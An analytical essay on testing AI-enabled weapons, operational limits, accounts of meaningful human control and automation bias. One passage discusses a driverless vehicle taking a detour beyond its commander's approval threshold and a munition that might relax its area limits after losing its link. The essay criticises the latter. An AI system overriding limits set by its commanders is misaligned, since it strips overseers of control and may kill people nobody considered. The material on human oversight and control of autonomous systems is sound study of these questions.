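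To show with 95 per cent confidence that it errs less than once in 1,000 encounters, the recogniser has to complete about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A recogniser that errs once in 1,000 encounters or more often would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time. If the recogniser makes one mistake, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,740. Even a recogniser that errs only once in 2,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If its developers corrected a mistake and repeated the same trials, they would be testing the software on cases they had fitted it to.

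*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages. It treats the result as a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Weapons tests often break both assumptions. For example, 3,000 video frames from one flight over one valley are closer to a single trial than to 3,000 independent ones.

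*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubts about whether the tests are independent eventually undermine the confidence gained from a run without failures, since the tests may simply have been alike. A few isolated failures can allow confidence to grow further in the long run, because they are evidence that the tests do not all succeed or fail together.

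Even a sound result holds only for the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose engineers divide 3,000 trials equally among 60 combinations of weather, light and terrain. Each combination gets 50 trials, and 50 trials without a mistake show only that the error rate in that combination is below about 6 per cent. A recogniser that erred once in 20 encounters in a snowy town at dusk, and never anywhere else, would average one error in 1,200 encounters and meet the army's standard. An army that spent the winter fighting in snowy towns would then have a much less reliable weapon than it expected from the test. To meet the standard separately in all 60 combinations, the engineers would need about 180,000 trials.

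### Rare events and an enemy who adapts

The number of trials needed to show that a failure is rare grows in proportion to its rarity. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

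Tests may miss rare situations. If one encounter in 10,000 involves an ambulance parked among guns, 3,000 randomly chosen encounters have a 74 per cent chance of including no such case. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, recommends looking for such situations deliberately through search-based testing, in which software searches simulated scenarios for those that make a system fail. So far, researchers have validated the method on ordinary faults and unusual cases, but not on jamming, false signals or blocked sensors. The method also can't measure how often a weapon will fail in a war, only identify situations in which it fails.

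An enemy makes a weapon's error rate unstable because, unlike the weather, an enemy can look for the recogniser's weaknesses and exploit them. An opponent who discovers that a certain tarpaulin confuses the recogniser will put it on every truck, and a failure that occurred once in 1,000 trials can then occur daily. The white paper concludes that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence about how a model will behave once an adversary is active. Teams playing the enemy can try to deceive a weapon before the army uses it, but they can only test the tricks they think of. Each new trick that appears after the war starts makes the old test results less useful.

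AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, add to the problem. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that old evidence stays valid, and concludes that agents weaken all eight. An agent that remembers earlier work changes from one week to the next, even if nobody updates it. Errors also accumulate over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 82 per cent.

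Richard and colleagues argue that testing cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. As methods mature, they argue, it could support narrower claims about, for example, how the system behaves on a defined set of missions.

### Duties before a war

Davidovic and Regan argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that states have a moral duty to deal with the difficulty of testing AI-enabled weapons before any war begins, because the way a state prepares affects whether and how it will fight. A state that fields weapons it has not properly tested makes it more likely that its forces will kill innocent people, or that a malfunction will turn a crisis into a war. The state therefore has to test rigorously and decide before deployment which tasks to leave to people. Rivals cannot judge a weapon's software from outside and may rush their own weapons into service,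 so Davidovic and Regan would have states publish how they test without revealing technical details.

They distinguish verification, which checks that a weapon meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification serves the user's purpose. A recogniser could find every vehicle of a specified shape and pass verification, yet fail validation because local tractors have the same shape. They say testing should continue throughout a weapon's life and start again when the army moves it to a new environment, though they admit "new" is hard to define. They also favour gradual fielding, in which the army gives a weapon more freedom as evidence builds up, as hospitals let junior doctors take on riskier work over time.

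Davidovic and Regan want commanders to trust a weapon's values as well as its predictability, a distinction they borrow from Heather Roff and David Danks. Soldiers trust a comrade in a situation nobody planned for because they know what the comrade cares about. Testing probably cannot produce this kind of trust in a machine, because tests show only what the machine does in the cases somebody has tried. A commander can reasonably trust instead the judgment of the people who tested the weapon and the limits they put on it.

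A country under invasion may object that it cannot wait for years of trials. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* partly answers this objection by saying that testers should compare a weapon with the available alternatives. A partly tested drone may be the better choice if the only other way to stop guns from shelling a port is an unguided barrage, but it is a poor choice if a well-understood missile could do the same job. The duty to test remains in either case, because an army at war can still record errors and narrow a weapon's use in response.

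### Unreliability and the case for a ban

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability, because reliability depends on the user, the task and the place. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if the marine carrying it keeps it clean. Similarly, an autonomous weapon might be too unreliable to use in a crowded street but reliable enough to attack an isolated trench system within a short period. Some critics argue that nobody should use autonomous weapons because they are too unreliable to distinguish fighters from civilians, but evidence of unreliability supports restrictions on use rather than a general ban.

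The logic is largely right, but skill helps less with an AI-enabled weapon than with a rifle. A marine can see sand in the breech and clean it out, whereas an operator usually cannot see that a camera image differs from the training data in a way that matters. Restrictions also work only if somebody can describe the conditions in which the weapon is safe and soldiers use it only in those conditions.

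According to the ICRC, existing law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan rocket, which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. That reasoning depended on the weapon's use in a city, which fits the article's view. None of this affects arguments for a ban that do not depend on reliability, such as the claim that machines should never decide to kill.

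### Opaque models and the law of war

A model is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Opacity comes in degrees, since engineers can sometimes rank the features that matter most to the output. Kwik and Van Engers argue that fully opaque models conflict with the law of war at three stages.

- **Before adoption**, a state must satisfy itself that the weapon can distinguish lawful targets. Reviewers of an opaque model have trouble showing that good test results will carry over to the battlefield.
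- **Before an attack**, the commander must foresee the likely harm to civilians and take precautions. This requires some idea of how changes in the surroundings will affect the weapon.
- **After a violation**, the state must prevent a repetition and, in serious cases, prosecute. Investigators who cannot find the cause may be unable to do either.

Kwik and Van Engers accept that no treaty mentions opaque AI and that the law does not demand perfect accuracy. They do not expect a commander to study a neural network under fire, provided the designers have found and disclosed its weaknesses. In the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Kwik and Van Engers, a main cause was that the designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them.

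In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Alan Schuller, a US Marine officer and lawyer, holds that a weapon's effects matter more in law than the process that produces them. His example is an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines by their sound, signals and movements, and attacks when its certainty exceeds a threshold that people have set. There are few civilians at the depths where submarines operate, so distinguishing military targets from civilians is much easier there than in a city. An army might also argue that it has always relied on soldiers and dogs without being able to inspect their brains.

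The comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks because a handler gets to know one dog over years, while an army may install the same model in thousands of weapons and replace it overnight. Buchan objects that, without a technical explanation, a model's good record may be "more luck than judgement".

Schuller also thinks the law forbids weapons whose lawful use nobody can reasonably predict, so the disagreement is mostly about whether tests alone can justify a prediction. Tests might be enough deep under the sea, where there are fewer kinds of object to confuse, but probably not in a town. There, an explanation of what the model responds to can supply evidence that tests do not. Suppose every gun in the training images stood under a camouflage net, and the recogniser learned to look for nets. Test images from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, but an accurate explanation would.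 The army could then learn that the weapon might mistake market stalls under netting for guns before anyone flew it over a market.

A plausible explanation of a model's output may also be false. Kwik and Van Engers say that an explanation has to be accurate as well as persuasive. The best way to check its accuracy is to use it to predict the model's output in new cases, such as an empty net and an uncovered gun, and then test those predictions. Requiring complete transparency everywhere would rule out some accurate weapons for little benefit, but a state that wants to use an opaque model among civilians should need much stronger evidence than a good average score.

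### Predictable to the user, surprising to the enemy

A weapon that always behaves the same way is easier to test but also to defeat. Schuller imagines a robot that enters buildings and learns how to use a laser to make enemy soldiers surrender. If its designers let it choose freely, it may do things no human would, such as deliberately wounding people so that their screams frighten the others. If they allow it only to kill instantly or wait, they know what to expect but lose much of the advantage of using AI. Kwik and Van Engers find the same conflict in weapons that learn in the field or act partly at random, because this behavior makes them harder for an enemy to exploit but also for their own side to predict.

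Designers can ease the conflict by separating what the weapon may attack from how it reaches the target. The commander needs to predict the kind of target, the area and the greatest likely harm. The enemy gains most from knowing the route, height and timing of an attack. A drone sent against the guns near the port could keep fixed rules for identifying a gun but choose at random among ten approaches, each of which engineers had tested. This makes testing more expensive, and the two can't be fully separated because the angle of approach affects the camera's view of the target.

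An enemy can also learn a weapon's fixed rules for choosing targets, perhaps from a captured drone, though secrecy can delay this. Letting the weapon loosen its own criteria during a mission would solve this problem but create a worse one for civilians. If decoys start to fool the weapon, the safer choice is to withdraw it until engineers have corrected and tested the criteria.

### Operational limits

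When tests cover only some conditions, the most direct remedy is to restrict the weapon to those conditions. The *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft being negotiated in the United Nations expert group, lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. A designer should build such limits into the weapon so that they apply even if an operator forgets them.

The weapon should search for targets only in an area that somebody has recently checked for civilians and that resembles the places where engineers tested it. It must also be able to detect whether it is still inside that area. If jamming makes its position uncertain, it should stop searching, because it may have left. A missile already in flight will still have to come down somewhere, so the commander should choose a safe place for that before launch.

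The longer the weapon operates, the more likely it is that something unforeseen will happen. Suppose a farm vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a gun crosses the valley on average once every 50 hours. The chance that one appears is about 2 per cent in one hour and 38 per cent in 24. The weapon should therefore switch itself off after a set time and require a new decision before it resumes. A limit on the number of attacks similarly reduces the harm if the weapon keeps making the same mistake.

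Target types should have features that few civilian objects share. "Artillery that radar has just traced firing" is a much safer description than "large vehicle near the road". The weapon's use should also be limited to the weather, light and altitudes covered by the tests it passed.

Updates need as much control as the original design. The model should not learn during a mission. Every new version should count as untested until it has passed a fixed set of old cases, including past failures, and new cases that its developers have never seen. If the results show that it now treats any kind of target differently, lawyers should review it again. Enemies may change their tactics faster than a full review can finish, so an urgent update could enter service early in a smaller area and against fewer types of target. Richard and colleagues suggest defining the conditions under which evidence expires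 and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A weapon should not be allowed to attack once its evidence has expired.

Records allow the army to tighten the limits after a mistake. They should include the software version, the sensor data, the stated confidence, the limits in force and who set them. Many of these weapons destroy themselves when they hit a target, so they should transmit their records before impact whenever they have a link. If jamming cuts the link, a second drone can film the strike from a distance. Once investigators find a fault, the army should restrict every weapon running the same software until engineers have fixed it.

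## What meaningful human control means

Limits on area, time and type of target let people decide in advance what a weapon may attack. Campaigners, armed forces and philosophers disagree about whether this is enough or somebody has to decide on each attack as it happens. Much of this argument is about what "meaningful human control" requires.

### Where the phrase comes from

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase to a 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. The group set three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry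 out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Meaningful human control has to cover individual attacks. One attack may include several objects, but the group Article 36 thinks control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. The group asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack" and wants states to prohibit weapons that do not allow it.

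"Meaningful human control" became a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. That month another group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called for a stricter standard, under which a commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of aborting the attack quickly.

Supporters of meaningful human control have never agreed on how it relates to existing law. Some see it as a principle for designing weapons so that their users can obey the law. Others want a new rule that would make a weapon illegal if people did not control it, even if it satisfied every existing law.

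### Control, judgment, oversight, authorisation and veto

A designer can provide one of these five things without the others, although people often use the words for them interchangeably. Suppose a munition is about to attack the guns shelling the port.

- **Judgment** is weighing the reasons for and against the attack.
- **Authorisation** is giving permission for it, with or without much thought.
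- **Oversight** is watching what the weapon does.
- **A veto** is the power to stop it.
- **Control** is the ability to make the weapon do what one has decided it should do.

A military lawyer may judge an attack well but have no power over it, and a commander may authorise a target list without reading it. An operator who oversees forty munitions can veto an attack, but the veto is of little use if the operator can't tell which munition is in error, because the attack goes ahead if nobody notices the error in time.

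An American delegation to the UN talks opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" by distinguishing control from judgment. In remarks quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the delegation argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment by reflexively approving whatever it recommended. It added that automation can put human judgment into effect. Firlej and Taeihagh separate direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Tests and built-in limits give indirect control. The main accounts of meaningful human control differ over how much direct control people also need.

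### How the main accounts define it

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that fits the weapons armed forces already use without controversy. They propose three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people have effective control over its use.

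They contrast two people who both depend on machines. One sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person has no meaningful control. The other is a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot gets all the information about the target from sensors and computers, but combines it with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether this shot is lawful. Nobody has to know everything. A pilot may rely on colleagues who chose the target, and each person answers for their own part.

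Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and someone who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding what is going on, does not really have control. They list four elements that human control needs:

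- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes require meaningful human control over each attack and at the tactical level, the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgment. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks in it. They set the requirement at this level because the law tells people to take precautions in "an attack" but does not specify how large or long an attack may be. If an army could count a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a commander could satisfy the law with a single decision while knowing almost nothing about the individual targets. Roff and Moyes want a control requirement to prevent such a broad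 reading of "attack".

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) borrows from philosophical work on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street does not meet the first condition, because they see the reason to help but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapt these ideas into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

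**Tracking** means that the whole system, including its users, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. For the munition sent against the guns, this comes to roughly three statements:

- If an object were not a gun, the munition would not treat it as one.
- If it were a gun, the munition would recognise it in a wide range of surroundings.
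- If the commander's reasons for attacking guns no longer held, for instance because of a ceasefire, the munition would not attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, much like the recogniser that learned to detect camouflage nets instead of guns.

**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what its effects may be. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier moment, as with a drunk driver who could not drive safely when they crashed but had chosen to drink.

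Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that the recogniser confuses tractors with guns but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility for every strike but believes the recogniser is nearly perfect. Tracing is not satisfied, even though many people took part in the decision, because none of them has both kinds of understanding.

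Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues that debates about control ignore how armed forces choose targets, and that meaningful human control may not be the best way to describe the human role. Ekelhof makes the same case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot flies to within range, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals guide the bomb to its coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment.

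Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people at different stages of the targeting cycle, often with no single final decision. The useful question is whether the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions. This account describes where control lies but does not establish how much is required.

People who call for meaningful human control commonly fail to say what it is for. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) identifies five common purposes, which lead to different institutional designs. Safety, responsibility and dignity are among the benefits people expect from control, and they can conflict. If a person checking a target-recognition system makes corrections that are wrong more often than right, safety is a reason to remove that person, but then there may be nobody who can answer for a strike. Someone who thinks a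 human should decide on every death might keep the checker even if more people died as a result.

### Five cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases.

- **Landmine.** Soldiers bury a mine on a path to stop enemy troops. It will explode under anyone who steps on it, for years.
- **Ship's gun.** A crew that expects a missile attack switches on an automatic gun such as Phalanx and watches it.
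- **Wide-area munition.** A commander launches a munition that searches 100 square kilometres of farmland for an hour and attacks the first gun it recognises. Nobody can contact it after launch.
- **Analyst.** Software picks targets, and an analyst approves each one after a few seconds.
- **Pilot.** The pilot in Ekelhof's example bombs coordinates supplied by staff.

Only some of these cases appear in the works, so many of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions. Judging a case by Davidovic's approach requires first specifying the purpose of human control, so the last column uses two purposes, protecting civilians and keeping somebody responsible.

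| Case | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Ekelhof | Davidovic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | No | No, because it responds to weight and not to who is a soldier | Only over where it lies | Fails to protect civilians, but the people who laid it may be responsible |
| Ship's gun | Yes | Yes, while the crew's information is current | Yes, if someone understands its limits and accepts responsibility | Yes, shared by designers, commander and crew | Serves both purposes |
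| Wide-area munition | Only if the commander knows enough about the whole area | Probably not | Not on farmland, perhaps in an empty area | Depends on the planning before launch | Protection depends on the area, responsibility on what the commander understood |
| Analyst | No | No | Not through the analyst, though possibly through someone else | Only if other staff have checked the targets | Adds little to either |
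| Pilot | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if the people who understand the strike can still act on new facts | Yes, but the organisation has it rather than the pilot | Both depend on the staff |

The ship's gun passes every test because the crew knows what it will fire at, the danger lasts for minutes, and someone can switch it off. The same gun would do worse on these tests if a crew left it running for a month near an airport. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with automatic defences of this kind, and nobody has seriously questioned their legality in decades of use.

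The landmine shows that controlling a weapon is different from using it decently. If the soldiers wanted to stop enemy troops, the mine does not track their reasons, since it would also kill a farmer. But if they wanted to kill anyone who used the path, it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result. They conclude that when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty of an unlawful attack. In their view, control is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use.

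The accounts disagree about the pilot because they assign control to different people. In Ekelhof's example, people at the operational level approved the target, one level above where Roff and Moyes require legal judgment. On a strict reading of their requirement, one of the most common kinds of air strike would lack meaningful human control. On a more generous reading, the strike meets the requirement because the staff examined this particular compound, so a person did judge the individual attack, which is what Roff and Moyes mainly want to protect. The generous reading fits their purpose better, but it doesn't fit all of their wording.

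A strike on supplied coordinates can also fail the tracking condition even when people make every decision. If reports about Minab are right, the staff would have approved the building whether it was a barracks or a school, however many officers were involved, because their records would have looked the same. Ekelhof is right that control is spread over an organisation, but mistakes are spread over it too, and each officer may assume that somebody else has checked.

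The analyst's role looks like the light-bulb case, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. If the software responded well to the commander's reasons, and the commander understood the software thoroughly, the strikes could be under meaningful human control even if the analyst contributed nothing. In that case, an army should either give the analyst more time or stop presenting the analyst's approval as a safeguard.

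People disagree most about the wide-area munition. Roorda thinks a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launch has done enough, while Asaro wants a person to decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss both views, agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that following the procedures guarantees it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including how well it can obey the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general could follow all the procedures and still be wrong about each of these.

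Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* offers a simpler test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. It helps because how much a commander can predict about the next hour depends on the place. A commander who has just surveyed an empty valley may know what will be there for the next hour, but nobody knows who will drive through 100 square kilometres of farmland in that time. Roff and Moyes seem right about the munition on these facts, but their verdict would be less convincing if it also covered an empty valley.

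### Too vague, or too strict

Critics say that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to bind anyone. Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a definition, it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that even its supporters have not settled what it requires. The UN expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is barely more precise.

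Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always meant the phrase to structure the debate. Roff and Moyes add that "meaningful" is only a placeholder for negotiators to define, and that merely telling states to obey the law is also vague, because "attack" has no fixed limits. This answer is partly fair, since the law of war already depends on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which bind commanders. But courts and armies have spent decades applying those words to cases. Until they have done the same with control, a state could declare almost any weapon compliant, so a treaty would need some concrete requirements alongside the general phrase.

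Others object that the standard requires more control than ordinary weapons provide. Horowitz and Scharre say this of the version from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown stone. If such old weapons also fail the standard, it does little to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

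They are right about recall and full awareness, but the comparison with older weapons is less reassuring than it seems. A person who throws a stone chooses the target, and a stone that misses does not select another, so most of the uncertainty is about where it will land. A commander who uses the wide-area munition does not know which object it will attack, and needs more information or a later chance to intervene to make up for that. Familiar weapons can also be bad ones. The landmine was accepted for much of the twentieth century, and it fails nearly every test in the table.

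### Schwarz on moral agency

The political theorist Elke Schwarz questions an assumption behind most of these accounts, that people working inside such a system can still think morally about what it does. AI-enabled targeting presents people as data to sort and rank at machine speed. Schwarz argues that operators lose some of their capacity for moral agency as a result. They come to treat killing as a technical task, asking whether a target meets the criteria but not whether anyone should attack it. Putting a human in the process then does little good, because the process has already shaped how that person thinks.

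One reply is that this happened before AI. Ekelhof's pilot drops a bomb on coordinates and has little occasion to think about the people inside the compound. But the problem isn't smaller because it is old, and software that produces hundreds of recommendations a day could make it worse. Another reply is that a designer can slow the work down and show operators more than a score. Whether this helps depends on how people behave under such conditions, which experiments on supervisors can partly show.

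Schwarz's argument is strong for the analyst, who may approve a hundred strikes in a shift, but much weaker for the ship's gun, whose crew is stopping missiles rather than sorting people. It does not refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because an analyst who no longer feels answerable for the deaths would fail their tracing condition. They also mention evidence that relying on computers can reduce people's sense of responsibility. But if Schwarz is right, it may be very hard to find anyone in a fast targeting operation who meets the tracing condition.

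### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with command. They define control as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene, and think it defeats the purpose of autonomy because it needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and slows the machine down while it waits for a human. Their model is mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits on risk, and let them work out how.

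Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a casualty evacuation. A commander tells a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, stay hidden, and report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. The researchers present this as the kind of initiative an army would want from a human subordinate.

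The vehicle probably made the right choice, but the example is worrying if the model is applied to weapons. Suppose the munition has orders to stay within five kilometres of the port, finds no guns there and loses its link. If it is then allowed to relax its limits to complete the mission, an enemy can give it more freedom to kill by jamming it. The harm could be much worse than the delay to one ambulance from a bad detour, because a strike outside the agreed area may kill people whom nobody considered.

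Mission command also depends on subordinates who have had the same training, can understand an order's purpose and will answer for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine. They think responsibility cannot disappear, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. Such a chain links the programmers who know about the tractors to the commander who does not, but it is still unclear which of them, if any, understood and accepted the risk.

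Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, uses the word "command" more cautiously. People struggle to supervise many machines at once, machines that act in milliseconds, and machines, such as underwater drones, that do almost nothing for weeks. Devitt proposes doing the thinking beforehand and recording it in an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

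The commander would first work through the weapon's decisions in simulation, with fast ones slowed down and slow ones speeded up. The directive would then describe:

1. the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses
2. the conditions in which it can operate
3. the types of mission it may carry out
4. the legal and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for which functions
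7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged machine
9. the records it must keep.

The comparison with medicine suggests that a commander's agreement must be informed. A patient's advance care directive carries less weight if doctors gave the patient poor information, and a commander who heard only the manufacturer's favourable claims has not really agreed either. Devitt admits that these directives often fail to achieve their purpose because illness develops in ways nobody foresaw when the patient signed. Devitt answers that engineers can restrict a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

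That answer works for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship. It works less well for a munition over farmland, where an enemy is trying to create situations that the directive does not cover. Devitt claims only that any justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, not that having one justifies the weapon. That claim is sensible and compatible with most of the accounts of control. A directive would give Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven a document that names the person who satisfies their tracing condition, though Roff and Moyes would still want a new decision for each attack.

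### What each account would have a designer build

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values, while machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo carries out the decision the crew made when they launched it. An armed vessel with orders to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making its own decision, and a naval mine triggered by the sound of a certain kind of ship lies somewhere between. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that experts have to judge where the boundary falls. Designers therefore have another reason to define targets narrowly, because an order to attack "threats near the port" leaves the machine to decide what counts as a threat.

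They also distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised when it does. People have more time to think beforehand but better information at the moment. They usually recommend settling as much as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust the plan, though this is not always possible. Elands (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, suggests that when more missiles attack than a crew can handle, people could exercise control "before the loop" by giving the machine a moral model it can interpret. The method is still at the research stage, and missile defence is the easiest place to try it.

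Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the launch screen for the munition sent against the guns would need to show the evidence about the target, the weapon's known errors and the state of the search area. Operators would train on cases where they should not launch. The screen should not let anyone approve a strike with a single tap on a coloured box, because an operator could then fire in response to a signal without understanding the situation, as in the light bulb example.

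Roff and Moyes would add an expiry time to that information, after which the launch order lapses. The munition would stay within the limits on area and duration that are already needed because testing is incomplete, fail safely if a part broke, and require a new order before any further attack.

To meet the tracking condition, engineers would test the munition by changing one relevant fact at a time and checking that its behaviour changed in response. For example, they would put a school bus beside the gun, or send news of a ceasefire while the munition was in the air. Limiting the munition's area of operation also helps, because it keeps the munition away from the hardest cases. To meet the tracing condition, the army would test whether a named commander can predict the munition's mistakes, and the software would block launches by any commander who had not passed.

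Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control should start from targeting practice. This shifts attention from the munition to the software that connects the staff. A designer who started from targeting practice would make that software record who made each decision and on what evidence, show each person what the others had not checked, and let an analyst with new information reach the pilot before weapon release.

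Engineers should ask Davidovic's question, what a human check is for, when they start designing the weapon. If the purpose is safety, they should measure how many wrongful strikes the check prevents, and redesign it if the number is close to zero. If the purpose is responsibility, they should find out whether the person understood the decision well enough to answer for it. If the purpose is dignity, the person has to consider each human being under attack individually, so the check cannot consist of approving a list of targets.

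The advocates of command are right that communication links will fail, and a weapon needs instructions for when they do. Designers should narrow what a weapon is allowed to do when it loses its link. An evacuation vehicle can take the longer road without approval, but a munition that cannot reach its commander should stay within its existing limits or end its mission.

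## Whether human supervision works in practice

Most accounts of human control assume that a person will notice when a machine is wrong and act in time. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) gives an example of how hard this can be. A large, slow aircraft is approaching on what looks like a hostile course. Its transponder, the radio device that identifies it to others, is sending a civilian signal, but the enemy has faked such signals before. The operator has little time to decide whether to fire. The system holds the data behind any identification, so the operator's decision depends heavily on what the system displays.

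### Four ways to show the same aircraft

Feldman and colleagues compare four displays:

1. The system declares the aircraft hostile and locks a weapon on to it.
2. The system declares the aircraft friendly and opens a radio channel to warn it.
3. The system ranks several courses of action and the operator picks one.
4. The system shows the raw data.

A verdict of "hostile" or "friendly" is quick to read, but it doesn't show that the civilian signal could be fake. A false "hostile" may kill everyone on an airliner, and a false "friendly" may lead to the loss of the ship. The radio call could still reveal a false "friendly", since an airline pilot would probably answer and turn away. Raw data leave nothing out, but the operator has to interpret them in seconds, perhaps under fire.

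Ranked options show the operator the alternatives and leave the choice to them, but Feldman and colleagues think this compromise overlooks how trust builds up. An operator may study the list carefully the first few times. If the right option is usually at the top, the operator starts to select it without reading the rest, especially when time is short. Suppose the top option is right 98 times out of 100. Careful reading then takes extra time in all 100 cases but can improve the choice in only two, and nothing on the screen shows which two. A faked signal is likely to be one of them, because the enemy designed it to fool the system.

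Feldman and colleagues suggest that people the operator knows should train the system for each deployment, so that the operator can trace a ranking back to a "mentor". This would show whose judgment the ranking reflects, but it might also make operators trust the ranking even more. They did not test the idea.

### When it is right to follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alarm. But an operator who makes a mistake by following a machine's advice has not necessarily shown automation bias, because the machine may have been more reliable than the other evidence available at the time.

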